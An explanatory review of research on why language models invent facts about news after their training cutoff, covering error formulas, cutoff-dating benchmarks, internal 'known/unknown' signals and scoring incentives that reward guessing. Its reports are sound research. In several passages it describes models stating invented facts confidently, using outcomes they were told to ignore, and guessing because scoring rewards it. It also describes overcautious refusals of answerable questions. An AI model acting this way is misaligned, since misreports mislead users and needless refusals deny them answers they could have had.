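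error rate when sampling = 1 − Σπ² = 1 − (0.78² + 0.11² + 0.11²) = 0.37

If it always names the likeliest outcome instead, it is wrong only when something else happens:

error rate when choosing the likeliest = 1 − max π = 1 − 0.78 = 0.22

Both results apply to a model that always answers. For one that sometimes abstains, we multiply them by q. When all m outcomes are equally likely, both formulas reduce to 1 − 1/m. Otherwise sampling produces more errors, because it sometimes picks an outcome to which the model assigns a low probability.

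This comparison assumes that the model's probabilities are right. Suppose the real chances are still 0.78 for no change and 0.11 each for a rise and a cut, but the model was trained on text from a period of falling rates and assigns 0.78 to a cut and 0.11 to each of the others. It will be wrong 82 per cent of the time if it samples and 89 per cent if it always names the outcome it rates likeliest. Making a model's answers less random reduces errors when its probabilities are still accurate, but can increase them when those probabilities are out of date.

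### Facts that can be worked out

Many facts are not arbitrary. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that a model could learn the habits of people who eat the same lunch every day and make fewer errors about these "predictable eaters". Their theorem doesn't cover such facts, because it assumes that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, replaced this assumption with the more realistic one that training text makes some unseen statements plausible without settling whether they are true. If each such statement has a 20 to 50 per cent chance of being true, a model that generates them will produce, on average, between one and four false statements for every true one. Generating more of them therefore produces both more discoveries and more errors.

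They tested the idea by further training two models, with cutoffs in June and August 2024, on the November 2024 version of a materials database. They then asked the models for the exact formulas of materials that first appeared in the September 2025 version. Each question gave the chemical elements, the desired properties and some information about the crystal structure. The models recovered some of the formulas, and they recovered more when a larger share of the training examples had a combination of elements that appeared only once. In a further test of one of the models on unseen materials from the training period, correct new formulas and false ones increased together.

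So a model can sometimes state a correct fact that nobody had recorded before its cutoff, which weakens the claim that models cannot get unseen facts right. But a material has the same chemistry before and after someone adds it to a database, whereas an election has no result until people vote. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about facts that did not yet exist at the cutoff.

### News that can be predicted

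Some events after the training cutoff are nearly certain in advance. Pęzik and colleagues had to discard questions about regularly scheduled events, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021, because a model could answer them without any news. In the formulas above, such an event has one outcome with a probability close to 1, so a model that names that outcome will almost never be wrong.

For less certain events, forecasts differ clearly before and after the cutoff. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compared models' forecasts on questions from both periods. For the earlier questions, the models had to act as if they didn't know the outcome. The paper used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always forecasting 50 per cent on yes-or-no questions would score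 0.25.

The models averaged about 0.11 on questions from before their cutoffs and 0.24 on later ones. Human forecasters scored 0.232 and 0.243 on the same two groups, so the later questions were hardly more difficult. The change also came at a different date for each model, in September 2024 for GPT-5.1 and January 2025 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The models had apparently been using outcomes they were supposed to ignore.

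Models would do better on everyday news than on questions from forecasting sites, which people tend to post because the answers are in doubt. Better forecasters would also do better on the forecasting questions. But even an ideal forecaster, if it must name one outcome of an uncertain event, will be wrong at a rate of 1 − max π, where max π is the probability of the most likely outcome. Good predictions reduce the error caused by a coverage gap, but only information about the outcome can remove it.

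### Models that are no longer calibrated

The bound on errors subtracts the calibration error δ, so it guarantees little about a badly calibrated model, and post-training can worsen calibration. The preprint by Kalai and colleagues reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, but afterwards the match was weaker. The theorem therefore explains why a pretrained model invents facts, but not why a chatbot still does so after post-training.

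Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid false statements by giving up calibration. They assumed that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and that very few are true. Under these assumptions, they found that any model that produces statements that were not in its training text, which they call innovation, will with high probability sometimes produce false statements, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone does not change this as long as the model keeps innovating.

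Any specific claim about the outcome of a later event is new in this sense, unless it happens to match an old forecast. The derivation for later events doesn't depend on calibration either. Post-training can change how often the model answers and which outcome it is most likely to give, but it can't supply the actual result unless its examples contain it.

Miao and Kearns showed that deliberate miscalibration can reduce false statements. They trained a small model, T5-small, on biographies, about 28 per cent of which appeared only once, and repeated 5 per cent of the examples ten times towards the end of training. This cut the rate of false statements by roughly 40 per cent. In two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, repeating examples at the end made things worse, but repeating them at the start reduced false statements by 8 to 10 per cent.

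Miao and Kearns think the method works by making the model more likely to state facts it has learned well. That helps when the prompt leaves the subject open, but when T5-small had to complete a sentence about a particular person, its accuracy stayed about the same. A question about last week's election also fixes the subject, so greater confidence about older elections would not help.

### A model that never answers

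A model that replies "I don't know" to everything makes no errors. The theorem allows for this because such a model is extremely badly calibrated. If abstentions make up 1 per cent of the training text and 100 per cent of the model's output, δ is 0.99, which is enough to cancel the rest of the bound. In the derivation for later events, q and the error rate are both zero.

A more useful model can also avoid errors. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues describe one that combines a calculator with a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to anything else. They conclude that invented facts are inevitable only for pretrained models that predict their training text well. A model with a coverage gap can't reliably say what happened, but it doesn't have to invent an answer.

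The preprint mentions another error-free model, which only repeats sentences from an error-free training text. In a changing world, this model would still give outdated answers, such as naming Ana Ruiz as mayor of Port Ellery after Tomas Lind's win. So would the database, unless someone kept it up to date. A frozen model therefore also has to recognise questions about things that may have changed.

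## Whether a model can tell that an event is past its cutoff

A model can decline a question about later news only if it detects that it lacks the answer. It could compare the date of the event with its training cutoff, or it could detect that it has no information about the particular fact, whatever the date. Comparing dates is difficult because the cutoff is not sharp and models often misidentify it. Detecting a missing fact is also difficult, because a familiar name may lead a model to answer when it does not have the fact.

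### Why the boundary is blurred

Training text contains gradually less about the news of each month as the cutoff approaches. Suppose that websites publish 40 pages about a month's news during that month, and another 10 in each of the next six months. A model whose training text ends on 30 June will have 100 pages about December's news, 70 about March's and only 40 about June's. Its knowledge fades over those six months, and minor stories probably disappear first.

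Training in stages also makes the current year less clear to a model. OLMo 2, a family of open models, had two stages of pretraining, one on a large general collection of web text and one on a smaller, curated collection. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) counted which verb tenses appeared with which years in each collection. The year at which the past tense gave way to the present and future implied a current year of 2017 or 2020 in the first collection, depending on the counting method, and 2023 or 2024 in the second. A model trained on both has learned from text that implies two different current years, and post-training may add a third.

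### Dating a model by Wikipedia's revisions

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff". A model's effective cutoff for a given source of text is the date of the version of that source that best matches the model. Wikipedia suits this approach because its pages change constantly. If a model predicts the March 2020 version of a page best, it probably learned mainly from versions of about that date.

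"Dated Data" collected monthly copies of about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023. It measured each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every copy, averaged the results for each month after discarding the most extreme values, and looked for the month with the lowest average. The method requires the model's token probabilities, so it works mainly for open models, but it does not require the training data.

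Three older models trained on a collection called the Pile best matched the Wikipedia of March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that collection. RedPajama, a newer model, best matched the Wikipedia of mid-2019, even though its training data included a copy from March 2023.

Cheng and colleagues looked for the reason in the training data. More than 80 per cent of RedPajama's Wikipedia pages were versions from before 2023. Most came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. New releases of the archive still contain many old pages. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their software often misses copies that differ in small ways, such as in their citation numbers. Falcon RW's developers excluded Wikipedia's own site, but the model still learned Wikipedia text from copies elsewhere.

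A model can therefore have read the latest version of a page and still have learned mostly from outdated ones. Cheng and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a model with a stated cutoff of 2023 for tax advice, without realising that its knowledge of the tax code effectively ends in 2022.

News reports are different because newspapers rarely keep revising old ones. Cheng and colleagues tested the Pile models on 500 *New York Times* articles from each month, and perplexity started to rise for articles from early 2020, when the models' web text ended. The effective and stated cutoffs therefore agreed for news, though this part of the study covered only models with cutoffs before 2021.

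van Adrichem and colleagues later compared the Wikipedia method's estimates with the known cutoffs of 13 models. The average error was 2.71 years. For five older models trained on the Pile the estimates were only six months early, but for the other eight they were between three and just over five years early. This does not make the method a failure, because Cheng and colleagues wanted to know which version of Wikipedia a model had mostly learned, which can differ from the date its training text ended. It does make the method a poor guide to whether a model has heard of last year's election.

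### Dating a model by news questions

LLMLagBench, the test by Pęzik and colleagues, needs only a model's answers. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and used a language model to draft about 8,400 questions. They then selected by hand 1,713 questions whose answers were hard to predict before the news came out, about seven for each week. One question is who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one, and its scores closely matched those of two human annotators on a sample of 500 questions.

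An algorithm then looked for dates at which the average score changed abruptly. In its simplest form, it chooses the breaks that minimise

cost = sum of (score − average score of its segment)² + β × number of breaks

where β is a penalty that prevents the algorithm from adding a break for every small fluctuation. Take the scores 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0. Without a break the average is 1 and the cost is 6. A break in the middle makes both segments perfectly uniform, so the cost is just β, and the algorithm adds the break if β is less than 6.

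xAI's Grok-4 averaged 1.67 until November 2024, its stated cutoff, and then fell sharply. The average for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024. The second drop is close to the model's stated cutoff of January 2025, but its answers had already become less reliable almost two years earlier.

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such early breaks may come from separate training stages. But in their published results, eleven models from nine developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have their first break on either 19 or 26 February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have ended a training stage in the same fortnight. The models may have shared a source of web text that shrank around then, or the questions may have become harder.

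The test also does not reliably separate ignorance from caution. A model may have learned about later events in pretraining but refuse to discuss them because post-training taught it to respect a stated date. Pęzik and colleagues therefore recorded refusals separately, but a refusal still doesn't show what the model could have said. The release date is the only firm limit on what a model with fixed weights can have learned. Paleka and colleagues advise researchers who rely on a stated cutoff to leave a margin of a few months after it.

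### Asking a model for its own cutoff

A model's own account of its cutoff is often wrong. The table gives some of the dates that Pęzik and colleagues collected.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Breaks in its news knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
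| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Where the model's answer differs from the developer's date, it is always earlier, likely for two reasons. The training data contains little about the last months before the cutoff, so the model learns little about them. The pretraining text also can't contain a description of the model's own final cutoff, but it may contain a good deal about earlier models. gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, which was the cutoff of the model behind the original ChatGPT, and may have repeated that date.

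The cutoff date that gpt-oss-120b gave seems to have had little to do with which questions it would answer. It declined only 5.9 per cent of the questions about events before September 2023, although most of these events came after the date it gave. It also answered most questions about events after its knowledge had really declined. A wrong date would matter less if models acted on it, since a model that put its cutoff too early would merely be overcautious.

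The experiments by van Adrichem and colleagues help explain this separation. They gave models the start of a sentence, such as "In 2019 there", and compared the probabilities of past verbs ("was", "were") with those of present and future ones ("is", "are", "will"). They took the first year for which past verbs were less likely as the model's implied current year. Across 13 models that had only been pretrained, this differed from the cutoff year by 0.85 years on average. Pretraining therefore teaches a model roughly which years are past, but an error of almost a year is too large to determine whether its training data covers last spring.

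Models learn to state the current year separately, during post-training. Before post-training, the smallest OLMo 2 model gave widely varying years across ten prompts. Afterwards it always gave 2023. When the researchers added 200 to the years in the post-training examples, the model gave the year as 2223, but its verb tenses still implied 2022.

Giving the year in a system prompt had a similarly limited effect. One version of the model repeated that year in 94.6 per cent of 351 tests, but its verb tenses matched the year in only 1.7 per cent. The best result for verb tenses among the newer and larger models tested was 53 per cent. Supplying today's date is still useful because a model can compare it with the date of an event. But a model told that it is December 2026 may state the date correctly and still write about October 2026 as if it were in the future.

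A model should not decline every question about a late date, because the answer may be in the context window. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) invented a consistent set of events for the years 2030 to 2035, including a typhoon called Kael and the results of the 2034 World Cup. They tested Llama 3.1 8B with methods that look up relevant facts and supply them with the question. It declined 72.5 per cent of the time and averaged only 17 per cent accuracy. These refusals were mistakes, because the model had the facts. However, the model is small, and the result does not show whether the future dates, the unfamiliar names or the complexity of the questions caused the refusals.

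### Comparing what models know with what they claim

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested directly whether models can tell which facts they have. Their benchmark, FinDendro, appeared in October 2026. It contains 2,226 dated facts about the United States between January 1999 and September 2026:

- 1,353 monthly values of twelve economic series, such as inflation, unemployment and the oil price
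- 540 month-end share prices of 50 large companies
- 333 monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's target interest rate, which rose, fell or stayed the same

For economic data that officials later revised, the correct answer is the value first published.

The model gets four prompts about each fact. In the first and plainest, it picks the value from four numbers, or from the three possible outcomes for the Fed. For inflation in June 2023, the options are 2.8, 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4 per cent, and the correct answer is 3.0. The second prompt lists every value twice, once with "I know this value" and once with "I do not know this value" and a best guess, so a single choice shows both the model's answer and whether it marks that answer as known. The third prompt is for a prediction, with the same kind of paired options. The fourth repeats the third but adds an instruction to assume that today is the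 last day of the previous month.

Two controls reduce the credit for lucky answers. Many economic values barely move, so a model could choose correctly for 47 per cent of the numerical facts by repeating last month's figure. Qian and colleagues excluded those facts from the knowledge score, leaving 1,007. For the Fed, "unchanged" is correct in 78 per cent of cases, so they calculated accuracy separately for rises, cuts and months without a change, then averaged the three. A model that always answers "unchanged" therefore scores only a third. Guessing would score about 27 per cent on the resulting 1,340 facts.

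The 78 per cent is a share of months, not of meetings. The Fed normally holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so about a third of months have none, and the rate is almost certain to stay the same in those months. If each month with a change had one scheduled meeting, the rate stayed the same at only about two-thirds of meetings.

Qian and colleagues placed the end of a model's knowledge at the last quarter in which its accuracy stayed above a threshold:

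threshold = chance + ½ × (accuracy on 2015–2020 − chance)

A model that scored 77 per cent on facts from 2015 to 2020 would have an accuracy threshold of 52 per cent. The researchers averaged accuracy over two quarters at a time to smooth out fluctuations. They placed the end of the model's claimed knowledge where its share of "I know" answers fell below half the level for 2015 to 2020.

| | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
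|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge ends | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | Q1 2023 | Q2 2021 |
| Claims end | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | Q2 2023 | Q1 2023 |
| Facts disclaimed before knowledge ends | 46% of 1,109 | 57% of 1,109 | 60% of 925 | 22% of 711 |
| Accuracy on those facts | 75% | 53% | 37% | 31% |
| Facts disclaimed after knowledge ends | 100% of 231 | 96% of 231 | 97% of 415 | 78% of 629 |
| Accuracy on those facts | 33% | 34% | 32% | 27% |

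GPT-5 correctly disclaimed knowledge of all 231 facts after its boundary. But it also disclaimed knowledge of about 510 earlier facts, and it could pick the right answer for roughly 380 of those. For instance, it disclaimed knowledge of Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then correctly chose 55.51 dollars. Fewer than a third of its disclaimers concerned facts past the boundary, so a disclaimer was a poor sign that an event was too recent. Its claims to know a fact were much more informative, because it got about 95 per cent of those facts right.

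Llama 3.3 70B made the opposite error. It claimed to know 22 per cent of the facts after its boundary, or about 140, and these claims continued for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to about the level of guessing.

The two models were nevertheless about equally good at telling the two periods apart. Llama classed 78 per cent of the facts from before its boundary as known and 78 per cent of those from after it as unknown. For GPT-5 the figures were 54 and 100 per cent, an average of 77. GPT-5 seems to have been more cautious but no better at detecting the boundary, though the comparison is rough because the two models' boundaries are three years apart.

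Llama's boundary falls in mid-2021, but LLMLagBench found no drop in its news knowledge until February 2023. Exact monthly figures are harder for a model to recall than the main news, so knowledge of them may well end earlier. The mix of questions may also have contributed to the gap. Fed outcomes make up 25 per cent of the facts before 2021 but only 6 per cent afterwards, so a model that did better on these than on prices would appear to decline around 2021 even if its accuracy on each type of question stayed the same.

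Either way, Llama stopped claiming to know facts at about the time its news knowledge first dropped. Its claims may have depended on whether the period was familiar rather than whether it had the particular number. This would also fit its results by type of fact, since it claimed to know 53 per cent of the economic values but got only 32 per cent right. For Fed decisions, claims and accuracy were much closer in all four models.

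When prediction prompts told GPT-5 to answer as of an earlier date, the share of responses that claimed knowledge of the outcome fell from 39 per cent, the rate for ordinary prompts, to 1 per cent. Accuracy barely changed, from 76 to 75 per cent, so the instruction did not remove the model's knowledge. A model's claims about its knowledge can therefore depend heavily on what the prompt implies it should know.

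These were multiple-choice questions, so the results may not carry over to free writing. Someone who could fairly answer "I do not know" when asked for a share price might still recognise it in a list of four. The format may also have made "I do not know" easier to choose, because each question named a single dated fact and included that answer among the options. A request for a report on the latest Fed meeting does neither. GPT-5's perfect record shows that it could recognise later facts as unknown when asked about them one at a time, but does not show whether it would do so while writing a news report.

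### Signals for familiar and unfamiliar names

Researchers have also looked inside models for signs of missing knowledge. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate program that breaks these lists into a large set of components, only a few of which are active at any moment. Some components correspond to a recognisable property of the text.

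Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this method on two Gemma 2 models from Google and on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked each model about thousands of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Then they searched for components that were active for one group but not the other.

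They found both kinds, and the same components worked across all four types of name. One component was active on real names such as "LeBron James" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Another was active on invented ones, such as a player called "Wilson Brown" and a song called "Turquoise Submarine".

These signals affect what a model does. When asked where a player called Leo Barnhorst was born, the smaller Gemma model answered Berlin, although it had no correct information about him. When the researchers artificially strengthened the "unknown" signal, it said it did not have access to such details. Strengthening this signal made the model decline almost every time across 100 questions about unknown names, and removing it from the weights made the model decline much less often. Strengthening the "known" signal could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown.

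The researchers found the signals in models that had only been pretrained, but the same signals also controlled refusals in the versions tuned for conversation. Post-training apparently taught the models to use signals they already had.

Ferrando and colleagues also tested the signals on 283 songs released after the models' cutoffs. The "unknown" signal was active for 53 per cent of the titles in the smaller Gemma model, 55 per cent in the larger one and 76 per cent in Llama. The "known" signal was active for 6, 22 and 13 per cent, respectively. So the signals respond to new songs, but the "unknown" signal missed nearly half of them in the Gemma models. Song titles are a hard case because many are ordinary phrases or repeat the title of an older song.

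In 2025 researchers traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. In conversation, the model appears to decline to answer by default. The conversation format activates a group of "can't answer" components, and an unfamiliar name activates them further. When the model recognises a name, other components suppress this default and it answers. It answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked the same about the unknown Michael Batkin, it apologises and replies that it has no definite record of him. When the researchers artificially activated the components for known names, the model gave Batkin a sport more or less at random.

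The account is incomplete because activating the components for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The researchers had to use interventions far stronger than the model's own activity.

### Recognising a name without having the fact

A model can recognize a name without knowing the fact it is asked for. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, who is famous, it named a well-known paper that he had not written. Some of the components that respond to known names were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these components, the model eventually declined to name a paper.

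*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured the difference between recognition and knowledge in four Polish models of different sizes. The questions covered famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 of each. Brzezinka trained a simple classifier on the models' activations, recorded before they began to answer. Given one famous and one invented name, the classifier correctly identified which was which at least 99 per cent of the time, even in the smallest model.

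The same models recognised the famous athletes but often described them incorrectly. Under a strict standard, the smallest model gave fully correct answers for none of the 42 athletes and the largest for 19. The strict standard also penalised answers cut off by a length limit, but the counts rose only to 6 and 33 under a more lenient one.

The models also made little use of the signal. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented people, they declined twice and hedged once. A model can therefore have clear internal evidence that a name is unfamiliar and still answer, if post-training has not connected that evidence to a refusal.

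Newer models can also treat invented names as familiar. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person behind 14 to 20 per cent of invented names, compared with 5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

### Familiar institutions and unknown events

News is mostly about familiar institutions and people doing new things. A question about the October 2026 Fed meeting mentions one of the best-known institutions in any model's training data. If recognising a name suppresses the default refusal, "Federal Reserve" might suppress it as "Andrej Karpathy" did, and the model would write about a decision it has no record of. The model would be more likely to refuse a question about an obscure new company, because it would not recognise the name.

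This is an inference from experiments on people, places and works, none of which tested it. Ferrando and colleagues used song titles that were new names, so their results show how a model responds to an unfamiliar name, not to a familiar name in an unfamiliar event.

FinDendro comes closer to testing whether familiarity alone makes models answer, because all its facts concern the Fed, the American economy or large companies. Three of the four models said they did not know at least 96 per cent of the facts from after their boundaries. Recognising the institution is therefore not enough to make a model claim a fact when the question gives a date and offers "I do not know" as an answer. Familiarity could still make an answer more likely when the request omits the date or assumes the event happened, and "Write a report on the Fed's latest decision" does both.

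Researchers could directly test whether familiar names lead a model to invent news by asking it about events after its cutoff, changing only the name of the institution. For example, they could ask who won the latest mayoral elections in Chicago and in Port Ellery, then record how often the model declined to answer and whether its signals for known names were active. If it invented a winner more often for Chicago, and suppressing those signals removed the difference, that would be strong evidence that familiar names contribute to the problem. If it declined equally often for both cities, the invented news would need another explanation.

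## Incentive failures: why models answer when they could decline

A model may answer a question despite clear internal evidence that it lacks the needed fact. This is an incentive failure if declining would have been better and the model answered because training or scoring rewarded guessing.

An incentive failure requires only a history in which guesses scored better than admissions of ignorance. It differs from lying because the model need not believe its answer is false or intend to deceive anyone. A student who guesses on a multiple-choice exam isn't lying either, and the examiner knows that some of the answers are guesses. People who read a news report don't expect guesses, so the same habit misleads them.

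Scores shape a model in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, part of post-training, software scores the model's responses and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers also compare models on standard tests, called benchmarks, and keep the data and methods that produce the best results. Kalai and colleagues argue that development as a whole therefore optimises benchmark scores, whatever those scores reward.

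### Why any guess beats a blank

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other response, including "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, then

expected score of guessing = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

and the expected score of abstaining is zero. Guessing is therefore better whenever p is above zero. It always is for at least one answer, because if one of a finite list of answers must be right, they can't all have a probability of zero.

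A model that picks two Fed dissenters at random from 12 voters has one chance in 66 of being right. Over a thousand such questions, it would get about 15 right and 985 wrong. A model that declined them all would make no errors, but it would score about 15 points lower on a benchmark that gives one point for a right answer and zero for anything else.

### What a wrong answer has to cost

Now suppose that a wrong answer costs L points and an abstention still scores zero. The expected score of guessing becomes

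p − L × (1 − p)

This is above zero only if p is greater than L × (1 − p), which rearranges to

p > L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75 per cent, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90 per cent.

Suppose a user asks on 25 October 2026 who won the previous week's election in Port Ellery. The model's information ends in June, but it knows that Ana Ruiz was mayor and correctly estimates that she had a 60 per cent chance of re-election. If a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, naming her has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the model should answer. With a penalty of 3, the expected score is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so it should abstain. For a probability p of being correct, answering and abstaining have equal expected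 scores at a penalty of p / (1 − p), which is 1.5 here.

Guessing at details is worthwhile only if the penalty for errors is much lower. If the model has a 5 per cent chance of getting the winner's share right to the nearest whole number, a guess raises its expected score only when an error loses less than about 0.05 points. The imagined Fed report with five slots had a 15 per cent chance of being right throughout. If an examiner marked it as a single answer, writing it would raise the expected score only if the penalty were below 0.18 points.

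In this example Ruiz lost, so even a well-judged answer would have been wrong. The rule gives the best average score over many questions, but only if the model's probability estimates are sound. A model with outdated estimates could follow the rule perfectly and still answer too often.

An examiner can get the same effect by rewarding abstentions instead of penalising errors. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns t and an error earns 0, the model should answer only when p exceeds t. If t is set to L / (1 + L), the model's best choice is always the same under both schemes. Kalai and colleagues mostly used this version because they found it easier to explain in a prompt.

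### How popular benchmarks treat "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards in mid-2025 to see how common right-or-wrong scoring is. Nine gave essentially no credit for expressing uncertainty. The ten included GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice exams; SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions.

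The exception was WildBench, in which language models grade responses to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give a 3 or 4 to responses that don't meaningfully help the user, and a 5 or 6 to fair responses with problems such as factual errors or invented content. A grader following these instructions might well score "I don't know" below a partly invented answer.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports how well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy. This doesn't measure how often they invent answers, because a model that got every question wrong and stated zero confidence each time would score perfectly.

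The survey shows that developers have had a reason to prefer models that guess, but not how much this has affected any particular model. None of the ten benchmarks is mainly about recent news, so this incentive would help explain invented news only if a habit of guessing on benchmarks carried over to questions about current events.

### Two models that score alike and err differently

Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how much accuracy alone can leave out. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on it, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, first without mentioning the scoring and then telling them never to abstain. The figures are percentages of all questions.

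| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini, told never to abstain | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, told never to abstain | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

Without the instruction, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made nearly four times as many errors. A penalty of about 0.08 points per error would have put GPT-5-mini ahead. OpenAI's earlier measurements, which Kalai and colleagues cite in the company's announcement of their work, showed the same pattern. o4-mini answered 24 per cent of questions correctly and 75 per cent incorrectly, while GPT-5-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent incorrectly.

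The instruction never to abstain reversed the order. GPT-5-mini gained 5.8 points of accuracy by answering another 61.7 per cent of the questions, so only about 9 per cent of its extra answers were right. It had been right to decline most of these questions, unless errors carried almost no penalty.

The comparison also limits the argument about incentives. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored lower on accuracy than an older model, so benchmark accuracy evidently wasn't the company's only consideration.

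### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which are questions that tell the model how its answer will be scored. In February 2026 they tested the idea on SimpleQA with four leading models. They also tried to reduce errors by having the model answer each question twice and judge whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained.

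The table gives each model's average score without this check and then with it.

| Model | Errors cost 0, rule not stated | Errors cost 1, rule not stated | Errors cost 0, rule stated | Errors cost 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
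| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column shows ordinary accuracy, which the check lowered for every model. A developer who looked only at that column would reject the check, even though it cut Gemini 3 Pro's errors from about 28 to 9 per cent of questions. When scoring deducted a point for each error, the check raised every score, whether or not the penalty appeared in the question.

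Stating the penalty helped even without the check. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18, so these models could withhold some wrong answers when the penalty was stated. But at stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, and would have done better by declining every question.

The small gains in the third column have a different explanation. Abstaining has no benefit when errors carry no penalty, so for that column the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead. The method therefore looked better under the open rubric partly because the researchers had changed it.

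The check would probably help less with recent events, because stale answers tend to agree with each other.

Smaller models may not respond to the size of the penalty. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) gave Kalai and colleagues' wording to twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. At a threshold of 75 per cent, they abstained on 20 per cent of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent should have increased abstentions, but the rate fell by 0.8 points.

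Moon then trained one of the models to follow stated thresholds. With a threshold of 75 per cent, it answered only about 1 per cent of the questions, but adding a request to keep the reply to a few words raised this to more than 90 per cent. The training had apparently taught it to abstain only when it saw particular wording. If that is common, a model that abstains appropriately on a quiz may not do so when asked for a short news report, though Moon tested only factual questions.

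### Outdated questions and reasoning training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. Some lack necessary details, some rest on false premises, and some, taken from an existing set called FreshQA, have answers that have changed since the models' training. The researchers tested 20 models, mostly from 2024, and measured how often each model abstained when it should have.

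Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. On the outdated FreshQA questions, models that were better at answering tended to be worse at abstaining. This is the study's most direct evidence about recent events, but it is only a correlation across a few models.

The study also compared two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced appropriate abstention by 24 per cent on average. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their intermediate steps but still gave a definite answer. Letting one of them reason for longer improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

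This average covers tasks from incomplete maths problems to medical questions, so it doesn't tell us how much reasoning training affects answers about news. *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, a later benchmark of instructions for robots (2026), provides some evidence of a similar effect in another field. In its tests, the GPT 5.4 models abstained less at higher reasoning effort.

Kirichenko and colleagues also looked at Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage of post-training. Training on example responses and on judgments about which of two responses is better generally improved abstention. The final stage, reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that software could verify as correct, made it worse. This stage trained the model directly on right-or-wrong scoring, so the result is better evidence for the incentive explanation than a survey of benchmarks. It isn't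 conclusive, because the stage also focused on maths and following precise instructions. A cleaner experiment would train two copies on the same questions and penalise errors for only one of them.

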